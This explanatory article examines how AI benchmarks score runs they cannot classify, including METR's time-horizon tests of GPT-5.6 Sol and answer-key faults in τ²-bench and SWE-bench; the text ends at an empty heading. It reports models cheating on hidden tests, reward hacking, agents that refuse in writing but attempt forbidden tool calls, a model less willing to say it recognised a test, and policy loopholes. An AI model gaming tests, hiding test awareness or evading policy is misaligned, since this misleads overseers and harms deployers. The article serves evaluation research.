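# How evaluation frameworks handle AI model behaviours they cannot classify or score

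## How an evaluation turns behaviour into a score, and what can fall outside it

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and applying a scoring rule to its output. Developers use the scores to compare models, and companies and regulators rely on them when buying or overseeing AI systems. Early tests of language models mostly scored a single answer to a single question. Many current tests examine agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database.

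An evaluation framework consists of the tasks, scoring rules, categories and summary figures used to turn a model's behaviour into a published score. No framework covers everything a model might do. An agent may reach the right answer by copying it, do damage on the way to a correct result, or ask a question where the scoring rule expects an action. Unlisted behaviour is behaviour that fits no category or score in the framework being used. A person or the scoring code still has to handle it somehow, and the method used can change which of two models ranks higher.

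### One test from start to finish

τ-bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra, is small enough to follow from end to end. It has 50 tasks. In each one the agent handles a customer's request about flights, while a second language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change bookings in a database, and it has a policy document to follow. At the end a grader gives the mark. (A grader is whatever turns a model's output into a mark: a test program, an answer key, a person or another model.) In τ-bench the grader is a program whose main check compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. Each run ends as a pass or a fail, and the published score summarises those marks.

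An evaluation can miss behaviour before any model runs, because evaluators see only what the tasks bring out. Real customers argue with airlines, but only some of the 50 tasks in one airline benchmark tell the simulated customer to keep pressing for an exception to the policy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, took 13 such tasks and counted how often each agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, yet GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy forbade. This difference would not have shown up if none of the tasks had included a persistent customer. The team also found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the policy. After they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents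 solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Then the agent runs, and the software saves its trajectory, the full sequence of its steps, including its use of tools. This record can include actions the agent didn't take. To work out the correct final database, τ-bench's grader replays the correct actions in the environment the agent used, and the environment adds them to the same list of actions. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents, stored that list as the agent's actions. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 such records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the file showed a complete correct solution.

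A bigger fault in the marking was that many conversations were never graded. τ-bench's grader runs only when the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation or the simulated customer signals that it has finished. HAL tested models inside different scaffolds, which are the software that wraps a model and lets it act. The Tool-Calling scaffold was specific to the benchmark, but HAL's Generalist agent was not, and it often sent a closing message and exited without triggering the grader. Liu found that the grader had run in 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's, and that HAL had stored the rest as failures. Liu then applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded conversations. On the 41 tasks whose solution queries or changes the database, this raised the Generalist's score from the published 0.30 to 0.43 and closed a 13-point gap between the two scaffolds.

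Most of that gain came from tasks whose solution only reads the database, where an agent that changes nothing passes. But in 23 of the rescued episodes, the agent had made the database change that the task required, so solved tasks had been recorded as failures. HAL's maintainers have since reproduced the error and added a warning to the leaderboard, but the archived numbers are unchanged.

Even a grader that runs and marks correctly can record only a pass or a fail. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent gets the same mark whether it fails through a small syntax error or by deleting a whole branch of the code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. In a bare pass rate, all of these look like inability.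 A pass can also hide how the agent behaved. Assessors for *AgentSpy* (2026), a tool for inspecting what agents do, reviewed tasks in which all three runs had passed. In some, the agent had worked backwards from the answer checker instead of computing the result, and in one run it had made a web search that nobody asked for.

An evaluation can also base a category on the wrong part of a run. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) re-examined the public records of GAP, a safety benchmark for agents that use tools. Of 4,855 runs whose written reply was labelled "safe", 1,002 contained forbidden tool calls. In 997 of those, the agent refused the harmful request in writing but attempted it anyway.

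The last step is to calculate a summary score. Masters and colleagues audited how 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents handle runs that break down. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. Eleven included such runs in the score, 31 dropped them with no visible count, and 9 logged them somewhere a reader of the score would not look. These counts total 51 because one repository has two scoring paths and is counted twice.

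### What can happen to unlisted behaviour

Behaviour that an evaluation does not list may go unrecorded, meaning that no mark, category or count refers to it, even if a raw log survives. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, examined the 800 scripted multi-turn dialogues in BFCL, a widely cited test of tool use. In half of them, the script at one point withholds something the agent needs, such as which stock to buy. Under the benchmark's own task definition, the agent should then ask for it. The scoring program skips that turn because the turn's list of correct actions is empty, so an agent that guesses and buys a stock is treated the same on that turn as one that asks.

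Liu and Han scored the skipped turn themselves by pairing each incomplete request with a complete version and checking whether the model attempted an action with real effects in response to each. gpt-5.4 ranked first of seven models on this measure but sixth on the official score for the same items. A one-line instruction not to ask questions raised gpt-5.4's official score in one category from 31.5% to 45.0%, but it also doubled the share of incomplete requests on which the model went ahead anyway, from 11.4% to 22.8%.

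Forced classification gives unlisted behaviour the nearest existing mark, usually "fail". This happened to HAL's ungraded episodes and to 41 blank responses out of 4,012 in *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, where human markers gave every blank a zero. Some of the blanks occurred because filters had blocked the answer, so those zeros are poor evidence of how well a model analyses literature. The practice still has a reasonable defence. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark drawn from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals and unreadable answers as wrong so that every model is scored on the same number of questions and none can raise its accuracy by abstaining on hard ones.

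Evaluators can exclude unclassifiable outputs before computing the score. *GYROval* (2026), which measures cultural values through choices between two options, drops refusals and unreadable outputs. It then repeats the analysis with each missing choice replaced by the most common answer to that item, to check whether the results depend on the exclusions.

The remaining possibility is a residual category, such as "other" or "unclear", for whatever fits nowhere else. Some published lists of AI hazards have one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly recommends letting a judge model, a language model used as a grader, return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Liu asks leaderboards to print the graded share next to the score and count ungraded runs separately. Most readers who saw "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would not have concluded anything about the Generalist.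 A residual category keeps the count accurate, but someone still has to read the cases placed there.

Researchers may already know about a behaviour that an evaluation doesn't list. For example, coding agents sometimes copy a bug fix from the project's version history, and a benchmark that only runs the tests will still mark the run as a pass. The evaluator can add a category for such known behaviour or close the loophole. If a behaviour is new to everyone, somebody has to notice it first, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that even the most careful designers will not foresee every shortcut an agent finds.

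If a behaviour occurred but nobody marked it, evaluators can regrade the saved trajectories, as Liu did with HAL's episodes without running any agents. But new tasks are needed if the existing ones never elicited the behaviour, and these are hard to write. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) notes the difficulty of building benchmark tasks that naturally elicit problems such as users' over-reliance on a system.

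### How much the unclear runs can move a score

A hypothetical agent makes 100 runs, passing 40 and failing 40. The other 20 are neither passes nor failures, perhaps because the agent solved a different problem from the one set or the connection broke halfway.

| Treatment of the 20 unclear runs | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Drop them | 40 / 80 | 50% |
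| Count them as passes | 60 / 100 | 60% |

The agent behaved the same way in all three rows. Another agent with 54 clear passes and 46 clear failures would score higher than it under the first two rules and lower under the third. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, faced a similar problem and gave three scores for one model.

In general, let *n* be the number of runs, *s* the number of passes and *u* the number of unclear runs. The pass rate then lies between *s*/*n* and (*s* + *u*)/*n*. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) traces bounds of this kind to work by Charles Manski in 1989, whose example was the chance that a homeless person has a home six months later when the researcher observes only some of the outcomes. The reasoning takes one line. The overall pass rate equals the pass rate among marked runs times their share, plus the pass rate among unclear runs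 times theirs. For the invented agent, with *q* for the unknown pass rate of the unclear runs, that is

0.5 × 0.8 + *q* × 0.2 = 0.4 + 0.2*q*.

Since *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer can be anything from 40% to 60%. The width of the range is always *u*/*n*, the share of runs without a mark. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets this out for missing data in general.

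Dropping the unclear runs implicitly sets *q* at 50%, the pass rate of the runs that did get a mark. This is safe only if the dropped runs would have passed about as often as the rest. HAL, for example, counted ungraded episodes as zeros, which gave its Generalist a score of 0.30 on the 41 tasks. If half the episodes were graded, those passed about 60% of the time, since they included all the recorded passes, and a leaderboard that dropped the others would have published 0.60. Liu's regrading gave 0.43, which implies that the ungraded episodes passed only about 26% of the time.

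There is often reason to expect that responses that cannot be scored differ from those that can. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway models' yes-or-no judgements, 7.09% of responses could not be classified as either. The rate was 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 28.4% for Qwen3 30B. The two models with the highest rates tended to write long conditional replies, such as "This depends on", so dropping unclassifiable responses removes hedged answers in particular. The share of lost responses can also vary with the factor being studied. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) tested whether names in a prompt change AI housing recommendations. For one model, 4.74% of responses were unreadable when the prompt had no name cue, compared with 2.37% for one of the names. The paper therefore gives worst-case bounds, which were narrow because few responses were missing.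 One rate observed at 39.0% could have been anywhere from 37.8% to 41.0%.

These ranges differ from confidence intervals, as *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) points out about its own. In that evaluation, 185 of 8,640 responses hit a length limit before they finished, which leaves accuracy uncertain by about two percentage points. A confidence interval reflects sampling error and narrows as runs are added, but if a fifth of runs stay unclear, the range will still be 20 points wide after ten thousand more.

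Even a small share of unclear results can affect a comparison if one system has more of them than the other. Masters and colleagues compared two systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues to fix. SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 issues, and Agentless submitted nothing for 4. The gap between their scores is 15.6 points if missing submissions count as failures and 13.3 if they are excluded.

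The bounds assume that each unclear run has a correct mark that the evaluator has not seen. HAL's ungraded episodes had correct marks, which Liu found. It is less obvious that an agent has "really" passed or failed if it solved a different problem from the one set. For such runs, 40% and 60% are the results of two scoring rules, and further checking will not show which is right. The evaluator has to say what the score is for. If it is meant to show how many software issues a system fixed, a missing submission is a failure and the score needs no bounds.

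### Why evaluators fix the categories in advance

Evaluators have good reasons to fix their categories in advance instead of describing whatever turns up. The main one, according to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), is that if the test conditions stay constant, any difference between two systems' results must come from the systems. Fixed tests also let evaluators follow progress over time and let outsiders repeat the measurement. Anthropic suggests that in a good task two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which is hardly possible if each invents categories along the way.

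Fixed rules also protect against choosing the criteria after seeing the results. The developer of the invented agent would prefer 60%, and could surely argue for it. The choice of criteria can also change scores on real benchmarks. On MLE-Bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, Masters and colleagues found that the same archived submissions pass 34.2% of the time if a pass means beating the median entrant and 13.3% if it means a gold medal. Either definition is defensible if the evaluator chose it before seeing the results. Social and behavioural scientists use a similar safeguard called pre-registration, in which they publish their planned analysis before they collect the data.

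A fixed list can miss behaviour its designers did not expect, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that static benchmarks may obscure emergent behaviour for this reason. But opening the list creates other problems. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to read trajectories, but only with a defined target, a written rubric and a check of the labels against human readers. Each change to the rules also makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones. When the maintainers of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, corrected the grading of its banking tasks, Liu found that gemini-3-flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth, although its behaviour had not changed. The maintainers had announced the fix and warned that scores from before and after it were not comparable. For their next major release, they put the old and new results on separate pages.

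## Cheating runs in METR's time-horizon tests

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its general release, and gave it scores of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three scores came from the same runs and differed only in how METR marked the runs in which the model had cheated. This choice can change the result 24-fold because of how METR converts passes and fails into a number of hours.

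### From passes and fails to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which it has an even chance of succeeding. The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage rather than how long the model works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

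METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average to do the task as quickly as they could, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model attempts each task six times, and METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve relates success to the logarithm of the human time, so the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from eight to sixteen.

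For a task that takes a human *t* hours, the predicted chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Fitting finds the *h* and *β* that best match the model's passes and fails. *β* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

The fitted curve hides differences between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from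 a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The suite has few long tasks. After METR (2026) expanded it in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human completion times for only five of those, and the other 26 times are estimates. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer. METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

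### What two marks can do

Suppose an agent attempts twelve tasks once each, two at each of six lengths. It cheats on one 16-hour task and one 32-hour task.

| Human time | Tasks | Passes if cheating counts as failure | Passes if cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 32 hours | 2 | 0 | 1 |
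| **Pass rate** | | **50%** | **67%** |
| **50% horizon** | | **5.7 hours** | **15.5 hours** |

If the cheating runs count as failures, the results are symmetrical, and the curve crosses one half at about 5.7 hours, midway between 4 and 8 hours on the logarithmic scale. If they count as successes, the best-fitting curve is much flatter (*β* drops from about 1.9 to 0.6) and crosses one half at about 15.5 hours.

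Two doubtful scores out of twelve can change a pass rate by at most 17 percentage points. A time horizon has no such limit, because it is the task length at which a fitted curve crosses 50% success, and a flat enough curve can cross 50% at any length. *How to game the METR plot* describes the same problem in real results. Only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the models it discusses, so one or two extra successes raised the horizon significantly.

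### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

METR (2026) defines cheating in its own suite as behaviour that improves a model's result without solving the task within the expected constraints, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy the task disallows. Sol, for instance, obtained information about hidden tests in one task and about the expected answer in another. The definition excludes legitimate solutions that the task's designers did not anticipate, although an automatic grader may still mark them wrong.

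Applying the definition takes some judgement. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then decide whether to change the mark. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

| How METR treated cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
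| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR said it did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The reason is clear for the lower two rows. An upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, and 270 hours is far above the 16 hours at which METR stops trusting its suite.

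The 11.3-hour figure is a harder case because its interval is not unusually wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR put that estimate on its public chart. METR computes these intervals by repeatedly resampling tasks and runs and refitting the curve. The marking rule stays the same in every resample, so the intervals don't reflect uncertainty about that rule.

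Other changes to METR's method have had much smaller effects than the 24-fold change in Sol's horizon, which involved no change to the tasks or the model. In January, METR added 73 tasks to the suite and removed 15. The largest change it listed for any model was a 57% fall in the horizon of a version of GPT-4. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%.

### What each marking rule assumes

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the time horizon is meant to measure what work a model can be relied on to do. A customer who asks for working software hasn't received it if the code merely passes the tests. The rule also stops developers from raising their scores by training models to be better at finding flaws in tests.

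But METR gives priority to evaluations that help it assess the risks of autonomous AI, and for that purpose the important question is what a model could do. A cheating run doesn't show whether Sol could have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Under the standard rule, two models with the same ability will get different horizons if one cheats more. An evaluator worried about dangerous capabilities would rather overestimate a model's ability than underestimate it, but the standard rule errs toward underestimating it. The 11.3-hour figure therefore looks more like a lower bound than a best guess. Even that assumes METR caught nearly all the cheating, because a cheating run that no reviewer spots counts as a pass under all three rules.

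Counting cheating as success avoids treating a capable model as incapable. Finding and exploiting a flaw in test software takes skill, and some of METR's tasks are cybersecurity tasks. But the task's length may not match the difficulty of the cheating. METR set that length by timing professionals, who generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. If they needed 16 hours, and a shortcut to the hidden answer would take half an hour, a model that used the shortcut is counted as succeeding at a 16-hour task. It has only shown that it can do something of unknown difficulty, perhaps equal to half an hour of human work. METR has no human time for that ability, so it can't place it on the curve.

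Discarding the cheating runs can bias the time-horizon estimate, because those runs may differ from the rest. If a model cheats mostly when it can't find an honest solution, most of the discarded runs would have been failures without cheating, and the estimate will be too high.

Discarding the cheating runs also removed the data METR needed most. Lee explains that estimating a time horizon requires both tasks the model can solve and tasks it can't, because the failures bring the curve down. If an agent's only failures were cheating runs, discarding them would leave only passes, and the curve would never cross one half. Sol's case was less extreme, but METR was left with no data for several informative long tasks. METR normally runs each task six times, so Sol presumably cheated on every attempt at those tasks. This consistency suggests both that the tasks had an easy loophole and that the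 model was inclined to use it.

METR already discards some human data, because it averages only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise models' horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time, which is how long the best models take to double their horizon, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A bias can cancel out of a trend in this way if it affects all models about equally. Cheating affects some models more than others, so it can still distort a comparison between Sol and a model that rarely cheats, even if the trend is stable.

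None of the three rules gives a good estimate of what Sol could do without cheating. The failure rule is the best of them for comparing Sol with earlier models, as long as the result comes with a note that cheating has probably lowered it. The success rule is the worst because it gives the model credit for abilities it did not demonstrate.

### What METR concluded without a usable score

METR concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It also did not believe that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities. For these judgements, METR cited scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

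This evidence is weaker than a time-horizon measurement would have been. The benchmark scores came from the company whose model was being tested, and METR's report does not name the benchmarks. A trend can suggest that a sudden jump is unlikely, but it cannot show whether one has happened.

The trend counts heavily against the 270-hour figure. METR had tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to 270 takes about four doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a rate of one doubling every four months for METR's original chart. At that rate, the increase would be some 16 months of progress in three. The 71-hour figure would take a little over two doublings, which is also fast but less implausible, especially as Mythos Preview's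 horizon may have been well above 16 hours.

In its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR noted that the time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes broadly matched its staff's impressions, results on manually scored tasks and other benchmark scores. That evidence supported a measurement METR was prepared to publish, but with Sol, METR had to use other evidence in place of a measurement.

METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions because of that review. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

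### Earlier and later models

Sol was an extreme case of a problem that METR had known about for at least a year. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear examples of reward hacking, in which models scored highly on its tasks by methods that defeated the tasks' purpose. METR revised the suite in January 2026 partly in response to such problems. It generally changed or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, they were easy to reward-hack, or their scoring contained errors.

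GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart on 10 April 2026, also seems to have a horizon that depends on how reward hacks are scored. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours if reward hacks count. The article is labelled "AI-generated", and METR's update log confirms only the date GPT-5.4 was added, so both figures need some caution. If they are right, counting reward hacks raised GPT-5.4's horizon by a factor of 2.3, about a tenth of the factor for Sol.

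METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. In early September 2026, the latest entry in its update log was for Mythos Preview, dated 8 May. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. It generally attributed such gaps to its limited capacity, so a missing horizon is not a sign that the model cheated.

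A larger update followed on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report on public models. According to Newsroom America, which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks to the suite and some that are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful.

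Longer tasks should make discarding cheating runs less damaging, because losing a few tasks would no longer empty the top of the range. Human scoring may also prevent some of the ways Sol cheated, since a leaked answer is less likely to satisfy an expert reading a design than to pass a test program. METR would still need to decide what to do with the cheating runs it finds.

The update also gives some reason to doubt Sol's higher scores. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in *The Information* and writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. If Astra, OpenAI's later and stronger model, has a horizon of around 40 hours, then 270 hours for Sol was surely far too high, and 71 hours probably was too. The comparison is rough because the account is second-hand and the tasks had changed.

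### Whether a separate cheating rate would help

METR could publish a time horizon for ability and, separately, the share of runs in which the model cheated, instead of combining the two in one number. METR said that Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest it had seen but gave no figure. With a published rate, readers would at least have known how much of the 11.3-hour result depended on re-marked runs.

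Some evaluators already measure cheating separately. CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tracks how often models take shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. A single capability score would hide these large differences, which are useful to know when choosing a model.

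However, a model's cheating rate can change with its instructions. METR believes that scaffold prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how much cheating it observes. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, similarly told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. Evaluators therefore need to publish the instructions with the rate, and rates from two evaluations with different wording are not comparable.

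A low cheating rate is also hard to interpret, because the model may seldom cheat or may hide its cheating well. METR took some comfort from the fairly overt nature of Sol's misbehaviour and from OpenAI having detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade monitoring. A finding cited in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* complicates the reassurance. Apollo Research, which also tested the model early, found that Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for Sol that such a model might recognise a test without revealing it.

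Even an accurate cheating rate would not be enough to correct the time horizon, because it doesn't show which runs were affected. Sol's result became so uncertain under the discard rule because removing the cheating runs left certain long tasks with no runs. A breakdown of cheating runs by task length, printed beside the horizon under each marking rule, would be more informative, because readers could see whether the disputed runs lie near the point where the success curve crosses 50%.

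It would still not show whether the model could have solved those tasks without cheating. METR could test this directly by closing the loophole, or forbidding it more clearly, and running the same tasks again. This would require more runs, and METR would have to retest older models on the altered tasks before comparing them with Sol. New loopholes can also turn up. METR had already removed some easily hacked tasks from the suite before testing Sol, and still recorded more cheating than it had for any other public model on that scaffold.

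## Correct solutions that the answer key does not contain

METR changes a pass to a failure when it finds that the model cheated. Graders can also wrongly fail a model that solved the task, usually because whoever wrote the answer key had only one solution in mind. Anthropic described a possible case when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI later reported many such errors in two coding benchmarks.

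### A basic economy ticket

The Opus 4.5 case comes from the airline tasks in τ²-bench. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) includes the policy the agent must follow. One clause forbids changes to basic economy flights. Another lets any customer, including one in basic economy, change cabin on the same flights and pay or receive the fare difference. Tickets in the other cabins allow flight changes.

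Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a task in which a distressed customer with a basic economy booking wanted to fly two days later. The answer key called for a refusal because basic economy flights could not be changed. Opus 4.5 reasoned that it could first move the customer to a higher cabin, where the ban did not apply, and then change the flights. It noted that this would cost the customer more. The grader marked the run as a failure.

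The system card, a longer technical report on the model from Anthropic, shows that the behaviour appeared in several snapshots of the model. It also took a second form, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this did not count as a modification. In one case the customer needed to travel after a death in the family, and the model's reasoning included the remark "This is heartbreaking".

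Anthropic then wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks and sent the fixes to the benchmark's authors.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 was level with Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks and ten points ahead on the corrected ones. The corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and their grading, so it is unclear how much of Opus 4.5's 17.7-point gain came from unforeseen solutions. A footnote in the system card also gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9%. Anthropic wrote the corrections itself, and the table covers only its own models.

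### Legitimate solution or loophole

Anthropic's two documents differ in tone. The announcement calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but adds that a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The system card calls the same behaviour a loophole that led to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". In the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi compares the two and remarks that the system card does not give Anthropic's opinion of the behaviour.

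The policy's text supports the favourable reading, because it permits each step. The customer pays for a ticket that allows changes, and the airline collects the higher fare. A human agent who noticed the option might well offer it. The benchmark's original designers also seem to have had nothing against workarounds as such. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an airline agent that refuses to change a basic economy flight and then proposes to cancel and rebook. Under the τ²-bench policy, though, customers can do this only if they booked within the past 24 hours, are flying business, had their flight cancelled by the airline, or hold insurance that covers their reason.

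The case against the model is stronger if it also moves the customer back down to a lower cabin after changing the flights, which the system card says it could do. The policy refunds the difference when a cabin change lowers the price, so the customer could end up with a changed basic economy ticket at little extra cost, and the ban on changes would have almost no effect. The same reasoning would let a customer get around the cancellation rules by upgrading to business, cancelling, and claiming a refund. An airline is very unlikely to want either result.

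When Anthropic added an explicit statement to the policy that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that it had interpreted the original wording as permission, and would not have helped the customer regardless of the rules. Companies that deploy such a model with a loosely written policy may see the same behaviour. Under the original wording, upgrading and keeping the better ticket looks like a valid solution, but upgrading only to downgrade again looks like evasion.

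τ²-bench could not record either judgement. Like τ-bench, it checks the final database, which for a refusal must show an unchanged booking. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a second check, on whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. A run that passes both gets a reward of 1, and any other run gets 0. An agent that upgrades the customer and then moves the flight therefore gets 0. An agent that ignores the policy and changes the basic economy flight directly also gets 0, and the booking software does not stop it from doing so.

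Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a reward of 1 might be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could reach the right database state without asking the customer to confirm. If the upgrade was legitimate, an agent can also succeed without receiving a reward of 1.

The designers had tried to prevent this. They wrote each simulated customer's instructions so that only one outcome would satisfy both the customer and the policy, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on the task, and revised the wording until they were certain no ambiguity remained. For τ²-bench, reviewers again looked for tasks with more than one solution. But trial runs reveal only the alternatives the trial model finds, and Opus 4.5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4 Turbo. An unchanged answer key can therefore become less accurate as models improve.

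### Tests written around one fix

Coding benchmarks have a similar weakness. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 problems from bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its change must pass every test, including those the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

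About 49 of the 82 problems had tests that were too narrow because they required details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. One problem is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, use the type hints in the code. The developers' fix included a new function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the problem description, but the test file imports the function at the top. A correct solution that uses a different name therefore fails with an import error before the diagrams are tested.

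Another 26 or so problems had tests that covered work the model was never asked to do. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, made a single change that fixed three separate issues with one function. The benchmark's problem describes only one of these issues, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven or so problems had other faults.

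If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best result OpenAI cited was 80.9%, which would leave less than three points to gain. OpenAI began the audit because the top score had risen only six points in six months, and it wanted to know whether the models or the dataset were responsible for the slowdown.

The limit is soft, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI also got each of the three models it probed, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to reproduce original fixes or details of problem descriptions, which indicates that they had seen some of the material in training.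 Narrow tests thus favour a model that remembers the developers' code over one that works out a different correct fix. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, more than the entire gain over the six months.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 had difficulty solving. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of all 500, and this is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

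### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

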